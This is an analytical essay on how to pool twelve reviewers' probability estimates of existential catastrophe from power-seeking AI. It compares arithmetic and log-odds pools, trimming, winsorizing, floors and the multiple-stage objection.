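Anonymous 2 answered mostly with bounds. The spreadsheet lists above 99% for timelines, or possibly above 0.99%, because the document is ambiguous. It then lists 50% for incentives, no estimate for alignment difficulty, above 80% for high-impact failures, far below 1% for disempowerment and far below 0.1% for catastrophe.

A note in the spreadsheet suggests that Anonymous 2 may have misinterpreted the last premise, which is that the permanent disempowerment of humanity, if it happened, would be an existential catastrophe. The nine ordinary numbers listed for this premise are all between 50% and 98%. Anonymous 2's answer, far below 0.1%, would mean that losing all power forever is almost certainly not an existential catastrophe. It makes more sense as an estimate of how likely such a catastrophe is to happen.

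To estimate how much a misreading might matter, we can use Carlsmith's 95% for the last premise and his 40% for the missing one, and treat the remaining bounds as exact, with 99% for timelines. The product is then 0.15%, at least 150 times the overall answer in the spreadsheet, and replacing that answer with it would raise the odds pool to 1.9%. This correction is needed only if the misreading also affected the overall answer, and Anonymous 2 may have arrived at "below 0.001%" without multiplying the premise probabilities.

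The spreadsheet also gives no reason to use 0.001% rather than a lower figure such as 0.0001%, which would lower the odds pool to about 1.1%.

### Soares and Kokotajlo

Soares's 77% comes from a shorter version of the argument, in an appendix to Carlsmith's report, which has three premises. The first is about timelines. The second is close to the original alignment premise, but it is conditional only on timelines because the short version has no separate premise about incentives. The third combines high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe. According to *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith gave these premises 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%, while Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

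Soares called these quick estimates and gave two reasons for thinking the result too low. First, he had not fully corrected for the effect of multiplying several stages. Second, a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises failed, for example if someone deployed a dangerous system unintentionally. Only the first is a reason to raise his entry in the table of reviewers, since the questionnaire asked about scenarios in which every premise holds. He also used his own, broader idea of a dangerous system in place of Carlsmith's APS systems, so his 77% applies to a slightly different question.

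But the wording does not explain most of the disagreement. Soares gave the six original premises probabilities of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. Most of his hope was that advanced AI would take longer than he expected. If it arrives by 2070, his second and third answers imply a 90% chance of catastrophe.

In his comments, Soares explained why he expected so little help from warning shots. He thought few systems could cause a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so a large but survivable failure might never happen. If one did, he expected governments and companies to waste the warning. As an example, he said the coronavirus, which he called a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, had not led to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous.

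Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling. But he replied that much smaller nuclear accidents, at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, had provoked strong reactions, and that a rogue system that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans and intense international coordination. He also expected researchers to have years to work with systems advanced enough to teach them something about alignment. He explained the gap by saying that he gave more weight to optimistic possibilities on many separate questions, and that these differences added up.

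Kokotajlo's numbers are inconsistent in a different way. His estimates of 77%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 98% multiply to 43.5%, but he deliberately gave an overall estimate of 65%. In a comment under the reviews that Carlsmith collected, he said that his real view was somewhat more pessimistic than the product, for reasons related to the multiple-stage fallacy. The 65% is therefore his considered answer to the overall question, and it includes a correction of more than 20 percentage points for the method of multiplying stage probabilities.

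Kokotajlo was nearly alone in adjusting his overall estimate away from the product of his premises. The spreadsheet has a number for every premise from him and eight others, and those eight overall estimates match the products apart from rounding. Levinstein's premises multiply to 11.4% and his overall estimate is 12%. Anonymous 1's multiply to 2.3% and the overall estimate is 2%. If multiplying premises makes estimates too low, nearly all of the twelve overall estimates have this problem.

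### The multiple-stage objection

Soares considered someone who divides an argument into $n$ steps and, trying to be reasonably uncertain, gives each about 50%. The product is about 1 in $2^n$ whatever the argument is about. Six steps give 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the multi-step format.

In a question for a second survey, Carlsmith later described two ways this could happen. Forecasters might not fully imagine that all the earlier premises are true, and so miss the correlations between them. They might also avoid very high probabilities even when these are appropriate.

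An invented example shows how large the first error can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world is careless about AI, in which case each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance. Otherwise the world is careful and each step has a 10% chance. Before anything has happened, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. The correct answer is half of $0.9^6$ plus half of $0.1^6$, or 26.6%. Each step that happens makes it more likely that the world is careless, so if all the earlier steps have happened, the second step has an 82% chance, the third 89%, and the rest nearly 90%. A forecaster who still answers 50% for the later steps has ignored what the earlier ones would reveal about how careful the world is.

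Lifland made the related complaint that Carlsmith's report focuses on how humanity might avoid a catastrophe instead of how it might reach a state where one is very unlikely. He compared the second approach to board games, where players look for positions from which they are confident of winning. Readers of the report tend to consider whether a particular system would take over, but safety requires that none of the many developers ever deploys a system that does. Lifland thought that this could justify very high probabilities for some premises, and that people hesitate to give them because they sound overconfident.

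Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state where no one deploys such systems, but he thought "winning" was too broad a target because it would include the misuse of aligned AI and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland replied that even someone who cares only about obvious catastrophes has to know which states are stable enough to prevent them.

Carlsmith's main reply to Soares was that some claims do have many parts. He imagined a prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Anyone estimating the probability of this should multiply the probabilities of its parts. The skill is in dividing an argument where it naturally divides, and if one cause connects several steps, that cause should be a separate premise. He thought that the case for AI catastrophe has at least two separate parts, that AI arrives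 and that everyone dies as a result, and that three premises was close to the minimum. He also doubted that scenarios outside his premises made up anything near half the risk.

Soares accepted that arguments differ in this way, but he thought survival was the outcome with many requirements. In Carlsmith's framing, humanity survives if any one premise fails, so cautious answers make survival look likely. Soares reversed the framing, so that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without all three, for instance if a less competent research community solved an easy version of the problem. His objection to the example is sound, but it applies to both framings. Each gives a lower bound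 on the probability of its own outcome, and the two men disagree about how much probability each leaves out.

A few reviewers produced estimates by more than one method. Soares's total fell from 77% with three premises to 69% with six, as the objection predicts. Carlsmith's hardly changed, at 4.6% with three and 5.1% with six. Even Garfinkel, a sceptic, was surprised by how low his total was. His answers multiply to 0.4%, and he wrote under the published reviews that he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. He was sympathetic to the idea that the structure had biased him downwards, and Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic to it too.

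These comparisons don't show which number is wrong. Garfinkel's surprise could mean that the multiplication was misleading, or that he had at first overlooked how many things would have to happen. Changing his estimate to 2% would raise the odds pool only to 1.46%. A bias shared by all the reviewers would matter much more. If the true odds were three times what each reviewer stated (the factor is arbitrary), the odds pool would rise from 1.3% to 3.7%, and the arithmetic pool would rise to 25.7%. The gap between the pools would remain, because correcting a shared bias does little to reduce the reviewers' disagreement.

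### Pooling premise by premise

An analyst could also pool the answers to each premise first, then multiply the six results. The spreadsheet has a number for every premise from only nine reviewers, so the figures below leave out Soares, Wallace and Anonymous 2.

| Rule, for the nine complete sets of answers | Multiply first, then pool | Pool each premise, then multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic pool | 11.2% | 5.6% |
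| Odds pool | 1.3% | 4.6% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 1.2% | 1.2% |

For the arithmetic pool, the order matters because reviewers who are pessimistic about one premise tend to be pessimistic about others. Suppose one person gives two premises 90% each and another gives them 10% each. Their products are 81% and 1%, with an average of 41%. Averaging each premise first gives 50% twice, and a product of only 25%. In general, if reviewer $i$ gives the two premises $a_i$ and $b_i$, and bars denote averages, then

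$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i b_i = \bar a\,\bar b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)$$

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when the same people give high answers to both premises. It would have been negative if one person had answered 90% and 10% and the other 10% and 90%. Each person's product would then be 9%, while averaging each premise before multiplying would still give 25%.

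Of the nine reviewers, Kokotajlo and Lifland are above average on all six premises. Multiplying each reviewer's six estimates gives 43.5% for Kokotajlo and 30.0% for Lifland, which together make up nearly three quarters of the total behind the 11.2% average. Averaging each premise separately breaks up their consistently pessimistic views by combining each estimate with those of more doubtful reviewers.

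A plain average is also the wrong way to combine the conditional probabilities. Someone who picks one of the nine reviewers at random to trust, and then learns that the first premise is true, should think it more likely than before that they picked a reviewer who expected it. So the average should weight each reviewer's answer on a later premise by the probability that reviewer gave to all the earlier premises being true.

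| Premise | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| Incentives | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| Alignment difficulty | 52.2% | 61.6% |
| High-impact failures | 57.6% | 66.1% |
| Disempowerment | 53.3% | 73.7% |
| Catastrophe | 83.8% | 94.0% |
| Product | 5.6% | 11.2% |

The weighted averages multiply to exactly the average of the nine products. The weighted and plain averages differ most for disempowerment, the fifth premise. Thorstad's 0.5% counts as much as Kokotajlo's 95% in the plain average, but it gets almost no weight in the weighted average because his answers to the first four premises multiply to less than 1 in 20,000.

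The geometric mean of probabilities is the same in either order because it involves only multiplication and a root. If $p_{ij}$ is reviewer $i$'s answer to premise $j$, then

$$\left(\prod_i \prod_j p_{ij}\right)^{1/n} = \prod_j \left(\prod_i p_{ij}\right)^{1/n}$$

Pooling the premises before multiplying them raises the odds pool from 1.3% to 4.6%. High answers to a single premise, such as 95%, have large positive log-odds that can offset the low answers. After multiplication, all nine products are below 50%, so every reviewer's log-odds are negative and there are no positive values to offset Thorstad's.

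Pooling by premise therefore brings the arithmetic and odds pools within about a percentage point of each other, and near Carlsmith's original 5%. This doesn't resolve the reviewers' disagreement over whether a catastrophe will happen, because the method discards the information about which answers belong to the same person, and much of that disagreement with it.

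## What do trimming, winsorizing and floors change?

Dropping the two highest and two lowest estimates before pooling lowers the arithmetic pool from 16.8% to 7.4% and raises the odds pool from 1.28% to 3.3%. The two pools then differ by a factor of about two instead of thirteen. But much of the result depends on how many estimates the analyst drops. Dropping only one from each end leaves a nearly sixfold gap, and dropping three gives an arithmetic pool of 4.8%.

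The pooled figures here are again new calculations from the twelve overall estimates.

### The three procedures, step by step

All three procedures start from the sorted answers, with $p_{(1)}$ the lowest and $p_{(n)}$ the highest. Trimming drops the $k$ lowest and $k$ highest answers and averages the rest.

$$T_k = \frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k} p_{(i)}$$

Trimming one answer from each end ($k=1$) removes Thorstad's 0.00002% and Soares's 77%. The other ten answers add up to 124.4%, so their average is 12.4%. Trimming two from each end ($k=2$) also removes Anonymous 2's 0.001% and Kokotajlo's 65%. The remaining eight add up to 59.4%, so their average is 7.4%.

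Winsorizing keeps all twelve places but replaces each extreme answer with the nearest answer that stays. Weiss and Roetzer, in *comb WA*, the documentation for a forecast-combining function, give the formula, which in the notation used here is

$$W_k = \frac{1}{n}\left[k\,p_{(k+1)} + \sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k} p_{(i)} + k\,p_{(n-k)}\right]$$

Winsorizing with $k=1$ lowers Soares's 77% to 65%, the next-highest answer, and raises Thorstad's answer to 0.001%, the next-lowest. The average of the twelve answers is then 15.8%. With $k=2$, the two highest answers become 30%, matching Lifland's, and the two lowest become 0.4%, matching Garfinkel's. The average is then 10.0%.

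A floor raises every answer below a chosen minimum probability to that minimum. A floor of 0.1% raises Thorstad's and Anonymous 2's answers to 0.1% and leaves the other ten unchanged.

The steps for the odds pool are the same, with log-odds in place of probabilities. Taking log-odds doesn't change the order of the answers, so the same people drop out under both rules.

| Procedure | Answers pooled run from | Arithmetic pool | Odds pool | Arithmetic divided by odds |
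|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00002% to 77% | 16.8% | 1.28% | 13.1 |
| Trim one per end | 0.001% to 65% | 12.4% | 2.20% | 5.7 |
| Trim two per end | 0.4% to 30% | 7.4% | 3.28% | 2.3 |
| Trim three per end | 0.5% to 12% | 4.8% | 3.08% | 1.6 |
| Trim four per end | 2% to 9% | 4.1% | 3.38% | 1.2 |
| Trim five per end | 2% to 3.5% | 2.75% | 2.65% | 1.0 |
| Winsorize one per end | 0.001% to 65% | 15.8% | 1.68% | 9.4 |
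| Winsorize two per end | 0.4% to 30% | 10.0% | 3.50% | 2.9 |
| Winsorize three per end | 0.5% to 12% | 5.5% | 2.80% | 2.0 |
| Floor of 0.01% | 0.01% to 77% | 16.8% | 2.56% | 6.5 |
| Floor of 0.1% | 0.1% to 77% | 16.8% | 3.72% | 4.5 |
| Floor of 1% | 1% to 77% | 17.0% | 6.10% | 2.8 |

The deepest possible trim, five answers from each end, leaves only the two middle answers. Their ordinary average is the median, 2.75%, and their odds pool is slightly lower, at 2.65%. On a panel with an odd number of members, the deepest trim would leave one answer, so both methods would give the same result.

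### Why the two pools move towards each other

Different pooling rules can produce results no further apart than the estimates they pool. Soares's estimate is almost four million times Thorstad's. Trimming the two highest and two lowest estimates reduces the ratio of the highest to the lowest to 75, and trimming three from each end reduces it to 24.

The two pools approach each other from opposite sides, and the reason is in what happens when a pair of answers leaves. If a panel of $n$ has average $A$ and the pair is $a$ and $b$, the new average is

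$$A' = A + \frac{2}{n-2}\left(A - \frac{a+b}{2}\right)$$

Trimming the highest and lowest remaining answers lowers the arithmetic pool if their midpoint is above it and raises the pool if their midpoint is below it. Soares and Thorstad have a midpoint of 38.5%, far above the pool of 16.8%, so dropping them lowers the pool to 12.4%. The next pair, Kokotajlo and Anonymous 2, has a midpoint of 32.5%, so dropping them lowers it again. The pool keeps falling with each later pair until it reaches the median, because the high answers are much further from the middle of the panel, in percentage points, than the low ones.

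In log-odds, the low answers are further from the pool than the high ones. The first pair has a midpoint of −7.1, below the odds pool's starting value of −4.3, so dropping it raises the pool to −3.8. The second pair has a midpoint of −5.4, and dropping it raises the pool to −3.4. After that, the pairs are nearly balanced around the pool. The third pair, Lifland and Garfinkel, has a midpoint of −3.2, so dropping it lowers the pool slightly. Further trimming moves the pool back and forth between 2.6% and 3.4%.

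The odds pool is fairly stable once the two highest and two lowest answers are removed, but the arithmetic pool is not. This is weak evidence that the middle of the panel is around 3%, because it depends on eight people at most.

### One answer per end is not enough

Trimming one answer from each end protects a pool against one extreme answer on each side, but Carlsmith's panel has two on each side. After the first trim, Kokotajlo's 65% makes up just over half of the sum of the remaining ten answers, and dropping it would lower their arithmetic mean from 12.4% to 6.6%. Dropping Anonymous 2's answer from the same ten instead would raise the odds pool from 2.2% to 5.0%.

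A shallow trim also leaves the pooled estimate sensitive to imprecise answers. If the real answer behind Anonymous 2's upper bound was one in ten million, it would be the lowest on the panel. The trim would then remove it instead of Thorstad's, and the odds pool would be 1.5% instead of 2.2%. With two answers trimmed from each end, the exact values of the four removed answers don't matter as long as Thorstad's and Anonymous 2's are below 0.4% and Kokotajlo's and Soares's are above 30%. Anonymous 2's upper bound and Soares's lower bound are therefore precise enough for the calculation.

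Rounding to one decimal place would create two zeros. Trimming one estimate from each end would leave one of them, so the odds pool would still be zero. Trimming two from each end would give the usual 3.3%.

### Extreme reviewers still count

Winsorizing keeps the extreme reviewers in the pool but replaces their estimates with the nearest remaining one. Winsorizing two estimates per end lowers Soares's 77% and Kokotajlo's 65% to Lifland's estimate, while trimming drops both. This is why the arithmetic pool is 10.0% with winsorizing and 7.4% with trimming.

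A drawback of trimming and winsorizing is that they give extra weight to the most extreme answers they keep. In the winsorized panel, Lifland's 30% appears three times and accounts for 90 of the 120.2 points in the sum. If his entry were 40%, the top of his range for any AI-mediated catastrophe, the winsorized pool would rise by 2.5 points, to 12.5%, and the trimmed pool by half as much, to 8.7%.

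Winsorizing one estimate at each end raises the odds pool only from 1.28% to 1.68%. It replaces Thorstad's estimate with the next lowest, which is fifty times higher but still just 0.001%, so the panel now has two estimates at that figure.

After trimming, the size of the extreme reviewers' answers no longer affects the pool, but their presence on the panel still affects which other answers are kept. Trimming two answers from each end of the full twelve-member panel gives an arithmetic pool of 7.4%. If Soares had never replied, the same trim would remove Kokotajlo's and Lifland's answers at the top, and the pool would be 4.2%, more than three points lower. If Thorstad had never replied, the trim would remove Garfinkel's answer along with Anonymous 2's, and the pool would be 8.4%.

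### Floors act on one side only

A floor raises the lowest answers, so it can only raise the pool. A matching ceiling, such as 99.9% for a floor of 0.1%, would have no effect because nobody on the panel answered above 77%. A floor barely changes the arithmetic pool, for the same reason that Thorstad's exact answer barely affects it.

As long as only two answers are below the floor, each tenfold increase in the floor multiplies the pooled odds by $10^{2/12}$, or about 1.47, which accounts for the rise in the pooled probability from 2.56% to 3.72% in the table. A floor of 1% also raises Garfinkel's 0.4% and Aschenbrenner's 0.5%, so each further increase has a larger effect.

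Published precedents for a floor differ widely. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) sets a lower bound of 0.01% on any expert's probability, because a stated zero causes problems for a logarithmic score. Applied to Carlsmith's panel, that bound gives a pooled probability of 2.6%. In *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, Satopää and colleagues (2014) used forecasts of 166 geopolitical events, and every question drew at least one answer of 0 and at least one of 1. They changed these answers to 0.01 and 0.99 (1% and 99%) before taking log-odds.

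They also mention two alternatives from earlier work. One replaces answers of 0 and 1 with 0.02 and 0.98, which they compare to winsorizing. The other discards every answer outside a range such as 0.001 to 0.999, and they rejected it because it ignores part of the data. For the twelve reviewers, the odds pool is 6.1% with a floor of 1% and 7.6% with a floor of 2%. Discarding every estimate below 0.1% removes Thorstad and Anonymous 2 and gives 7.4%.

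Satopää and colleagues found that the exact floor made little difference to their results, provided it kept extreme answers from having great influence, but this finding doesn't carry over to the reviewers' estimates. They collected probabilities to two decimal places, so the smallest answer above zero was 1%, and replacing 0 with 1% changed a forecast by the smallest possible step. A 1% floor multiplies Thorstad's answer by 50,000.

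The result also depends on whether the floor applies to the premises or to the total. Only two of Thorstad's six premises are below 1%, and raising those two to 1% makes his total about 0.0004% and the odds pool 1.6%. Raising his overall estimate to 1% instead contributes to a pool of 6.1%. A floor on the total is much harder to defend, because it requires assuming that no chain of unlikely steps can be less likely than 1%, while a floor on the premises requires assuming that nobody can judge a single step more finely than 1%.

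### The choice of depth can decide the headline

An analyst could choose a procedure that makes the reviewers appear to agree with either of Carlsmith's estimates. Trimming three answers from each end gives an arithmetic pool of 4.8%, close to his original 5%, while trimming one from each end gives 12.4%, in line with his later figure of above 10%. An odds pool with a floor of 0.5% also gives 4.9%. Each procedure can be made to sound reasonable ("a trimmed mean, to limit the effect of outliers"), and a reader who saw only the final number couldn't tell how many others the analyst had tried.

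Choosing how many answers to trim after seeing them can go wrong even when the analyst acts in good faith. An analyst who looks at the sorted answers will notice large gaps between 0.001% and 0.4% and between 30% and 65%, so trimming two answers from each end will seem natural. If the answers had been slightly different, trimming one or three from each end might have seemed just as natural to the same analyst. The result doesn't include the uncertainty from that choice.

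The remedy is to choose the procedure before anyone answers. Open Philanthropy could have stated in the questionnaire that it would trim two answers from each end, or that it would treat anything below 0.1% as 0.1%. Announcing a floor in advance also gives reviewers a chance to object to it. It is too late to do this for the twelve reviewers, whose answers are public, and the rows in the table above were also chosen after those answers were known. An analyst can still show the result at every trimming depth, or use a depth chosen by people who had never seen these answers.

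Even at a fixed depth, the result isn't stable. The table compares the pools without and with Lifland's and Levinstein's reviews, which came later than the other ten.

| Rule | First ten reviewers | All twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic pool, untrimmed | 15.9% | 16.8% |
| Arithmetic pool, two per end trimmed | 2.9% | 7.4% |
| Arithmetic pool, two per end winsorized | 3.6% | 10.0% |
| Odds pool, two per end trimmed | 1.7% | 3.3% |
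| Median | 2% | 2.75% |

The untrimmed average barely moved when the last two reviews were added, but the trimmed average more than doubled. None of the first ten reviewers gave an estimate between Nanda's 9% and Kokotajlo's 65%, so a trim of two removed everyone above 9%. The last two estimates, Lifland's 30% and Levinstein's 12%, fell within that gap and were not trimmed. Trimming makes a pool robust to the size of the most extreme estimates, but on a panel this small it can make the pool more sensitive to which estimates fall just inside the cut.

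### What tests of robust averages have found

The best-known recommendation on how much to trim or winsorize comes from Jose and Winkler (2008), in *Simple robust averages of forecasts*. They found trimmed and winsorized means slightly more accurate than the ordinary mean, with a lower risk of large errors. The two methods did not differ greatly from each other. They suggest trimming 10 to 30% of the forecasts or winsorizing 15 to 45%, with higher percentages when the forecasts vary more.

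If those percentages count both ends together, one answer per end is 17% of a twelve-person panel and two per end is 33%. The recommendation then allows trimming one per end, or winsorizing one or two. Estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers vary enormously, so the advice to adjust more answers when forecasts vary more favors winsorizing two per end, which gives 10.0% under the arithmetic rule. But the advice was for averaging forecasts directly, and it doesn't cover whether to average probabilities or log-odds. Winsorizing two per end with log-odds gives 3.5%.

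According to Weiss and Roetzer, Jose and Winkler preferred winsorizing because it treats outliers less drastically. The function Weiss and Roetzer document can also choose the winsorizing depth by minimising a measure of forecast error. This works well when there are past outcomes to compare forecasts with, but there are none for AI catastrophe.

*Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl, 2014) is the closest study for probabilities. As forecasters become more diverse, an arithmetic pool of their forecasts tends towards underconfidence, meaning that it spreads its probability too widely. Trimming the outer forecasts reduces this. When forecasters are overconfident and much alike, the arithmetic pool stays overconfident, and the paper proposes trimming the moderate forecasts instead. In data from the US and European Surveys of Professional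 Forecasters, trimmed pools could outperform the untrimmed one.

Carlsmith's reviewers are a diverse group, so outer trimming suits them. Removing the two middle answers instead would widen the gap between the two pools, giving an arithmetic pool of 19.6% and an odds pool of 1.1%.

Trimming may also help an average of small probabilities by reducing the effect of random errors. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* points out that the probability scale is compressed near 0 and 1, so random errors push an average towards 50%. Suppose two people should both say 1%, but one multiplies the odds by ten and the other divides them by ten. They answer 9.2% and 0.1%, and the average is 4.6%. According to the paper, the median doesn't have this problem, and arguably neither does the average of log-odds. If the reviewers disagreed mostly because of random error, trimming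 would correct the arithmetic pool by lowering it from 16.8% towards 3%.

An extreme estimate may not be random error. Powell, Satopää and colleagues (2016), in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, start from evidence that attention to contrarian minorities can improve a group's forecast, and trimming removes those minorities' estimates. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity*, model experts as differing because they have seen different evidence. In that model, an expert who has seen more evidence tends to give a more extreme probability, so trimming can remove the best-informed expert's estimate.

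Recent tests mostly use forecasts by language models. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that makes ten separate forecasts for each question, close to the number of reviewers on Carlsmith's panel. The paper measures accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better. One forecast chosen at random scored 0.1199, and the plain mean of the ten scored 0.1140 before any statistical correction. Dropping the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging, or taking the median, performed about as well as the plain mean. But ten runs of one system probably disagree far less than Soares and Thorstad do, and trimming has little effect when there are few outliers.

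The evidence from human forecasters is a little more favourable to robust methods. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) used the first thirty forecasts on each question in forecasting tournaments and found that the median generally did better than the mean. It also tested keeping only the ten or twenty forecasts that ranked highest on indicators such as the quality of the written explanation. Fewer of these selections beat the median than beat the mean. Selecting by explanation is an attractive alternative for Carlsmith's panel because the reviews are public and long, but someone would have to grade them without seeing the reviewers' probabilities.

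*Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) comes closer to studying rare events. Value-at-risk is a loss that an investment should exceed only with some small probability, and expected shortfall is the average loss when it does. The study tested several kinds of trimming and used the data to choose how much to trim. For a version that removed the highest value-at-risk forecasts and the lowest shortfall forecasts, the chosen amount was mostly above zero. For two versions that trimmed differently, it was negligible, and the result closely matched the simple average. Which side to trim, and whether to trim at all, depended on which way the forecasts were wrong, which becomes clear within days in financial markets.

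None of these studies tests trimming on a dozen people's probabilities for a single event that may be very unlikely. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar do mention an earlier study of 69 international events in which the most expert group averaged only 3.4 forecasters per event, but that study examined pushing averages towards 0 or 1, not trimming them. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), on combining forecasts from weaker language models, includes the arithmetic, harmonic and log-odds means and the median as its classical rules, but no trimmed mean.

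Even with a well-designed test, it would be hard to tell which of two forecasts this low is more accurate. If the event doesn't happen, forecasts of 1.3% and 3.3% differ in Brier score by less than 0.001. Across 100 comparable questions, the lower forecast implies about one event and the higher about three, so it would take several hundred resolved questions to tell which depth of trimming was right.

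## Should an extreme answer be allowed to move the pool?

An extreme answer should move the pool if the reviewer who gave it knows something the others don't. If it only reflects a different guess about the same evidence, there is much less reason to let its exact size affect the result. Supporters of the odds pool usually have the first situation in mind, and supporters of the average usually have the second.

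The figures for the twelve reviewers are again new calculations from their overall estimates.

### The informed insider

Jaime Sevilla argues for the odds pool using the example of an outsider and an insider. The outsider knows little and gives an event a probability of about 10%. The insider has privileged information and gives a very low probability. Sevilla thinks the pooled figure should depend on whether the insider says 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, because the second answer reflects much stronger evidence.

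| Outsider | Insider | Arithmetic pool | Odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 5.05% | 1.04% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 5.005% | 0.33% |

The average barely changes, so a reader who saw only the average would learn almost nothing about how strong the insider's evidence was.

The example is persuasive because we know who the insider is, but the odds pool doesn't use that fact. If the well-informed person had said 10% and someone who had barely thought about the question had said 0.1%, the odds pool would still be 1.04%. And if the insider knows everything the outsider knows and more, the right answer is the insider's 0.1%, and both pools are too high. The example supports giving informed people more weight. It supports an equally weighted odds pool only if extreme answers tend to come from informed people.

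### Updating before or after pooling

Sevilla's other main argument is that the odds pool has a property called external Bayesianity. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) describes this as the requirement that pooling people's updated probabilities gives the same result as pooling their original probabilities and then updating. Geometric pooling has this property, but linear pooling doesn't.

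For example, suppose researchers find evidence that all twelve reviewers agree is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. Under Bayes' rule, each reviewer should multiply their odds of catastrophe by ten.

| Rule | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Odds pool | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Arithmetic pool | 66.9% | 37.5% |

Multiplying everyone's odds by ten multiplies their geometric mean by ten, so the order makes no difference to the odds pool. It changes the arithmetic pool by almost 30 percentage points, which looks like a serious inconsistency because the reviewers and the evidence are the same in both columns.

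But the discovery is also evidence about which reviewers to trust. Soares thought catastrophe likely, so he would have given the discovery nearly eight times the probability that Thorstad would have. Someone who gave all twelve reviewers equal weight beforehand should now give more weight to those who found the discovery less surprising. Soares's weight rises from 8.3% to 26.3%, and Thorstad's falls to 3.3%. Averaging the updated probabilities with these new weights gives 66.9%, the same as pooling before updating.

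The average is therefore inconsistent only if the weights stay equal after some reviewers have predicted better than others. The odds pool avoids this problem by keeping the weights fixed whatever happens, which is convenient but not clearly desirable. External Bayesianity also applies only when everyone agrees on how strong the evidence is. Soares and Carlsmith disagree about what a large but survivable AI accident would show, so they might well update by different amounts after one.

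Baccelli and Stewart give another argument for geometric pooling. An ideal Bayesian would treat other people's stated probabilities as evidence and update on them, which is called supra-Bayesianism. Baccelli and Stewart prove that, under certain assumptions, geometric pooling gives the same answer as this updating. Earlier work had shown that linear pooling with positive weights can do so only in trivial cases.

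The assumptions are demanding. Everyone must start from the same probabilities, receive true private information, update on it correctly, and know what kinds of information the others might have received. Baccelli and Stewart suggest picturing scientists who start from a common hypothesis, divide the experiments among themselves and then share the results. They also cite the game theorist Robert Aumann, who thought reconciling people's probabilities makes sense as an indirect way of exchanging information, but not when people simply started from different assumptions.

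### A bet worth taking

The philosopher Toby Ord objected to Sevilla's recommendation with an example of a choice between two options. The first is worth 10 for certain, and the second is worth 500 if it succeeds and nothing otherwise. One expert puts the second option's chance of success at 10%, and another puts it at 0.1%.

The gamble has an expected value of 25.25 using the average, 5.05%, and about 5 using the odds pool, about 1%, so it is the better option only if we use the average. Ord thinks the average gives the better advice.

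Ord then lowers the second expert's estimate to one in a billion. The average is still 5%, but the odds pool falls to about 0.001%. Anyone who relied on the odds pool would turn down the gamble even if the prize were 500,000. He finds this crazy, because one of the two experts still thinks there is a 10% chance of winning.

Raising the prize doesn't solve the problem. If the prize is $V$ and the second expert's probability is $\varepsilon$, the odds pool is roughly $\sqrt{\varepsilon/9}$ when $\varepsilon$ is small, so the gamble looks worse than a certain 10 whenever

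$$\varepsilon < \frac{900}{V^2}$$

For any prize $V$, a low enough second estimate would make the gamble not worth taking under the odds pool. If the two estimates are averaged instead, the first expert's 10% keeps the expected value at $V/20$ or higher.

The average does well here because expected value is proportional to probability. If each expert has a 50% chance of being right, the gamble's expected value is halfway between the values the two experts would calculate. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* starts from the same kind of uncertainty. If one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and you have no idea which to trust, it recommends the average of 5.5% rather than the odds pool of 3.2%.

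It also objects that averaging log-odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. This can't happen when an event either happens or doesn't, but it can with three outcomes. If one person gives three outcomes 80%, 10% and 10%, and another gives them 10%, 80% and 10%, pooling the odds for each outcome separately gives 40%, 40% and 10%, which add up to only 90%. An analyst can rescale them, but the answer then depends on how the outcomes are divided, as it did when the reviewers' "no catastrophe" was split in two.

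Ord did not claim that the average is always best. In another of his examples, two experts put an institution's annual chance of failing at 10% and 0.1%. The average, 5.05%, suggests that it will last about 20 years, and the odds pool, about 1%, suggests about 100. But the experts' own figures imply 10 and 1,000 years, so if either expert could be right, the expected lifespan is 505 years. Ord preferred this last calculation, and neither pool of the annual risks gives the same result.

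The example doesn't really count against averaging, though. If either expert could be right, the chance of failure in the first year is 5.05%. Each year the institution survives is evidence for the more optimistic expert, so the weights should change, as they did after the hypothetical discovery about AI. After ten years without a failure, the chance of failure in the next year falls to about 2.7%. The 20-year estimate is wrong because it applies the first year's probability to every later year.

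### Rival models and considered views

One reply to Ord was that calibrated experts almost never disagree that much. If one person says a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads and another says one in a trillion, either the second has seen the coin or something has gone badly wrong. A forecaster who would really bet at extreme odds deserves a lot of weight. Another participant added that extreme probabilities are more believable when forecasters are scored, because one confident mistake would ruin their record.

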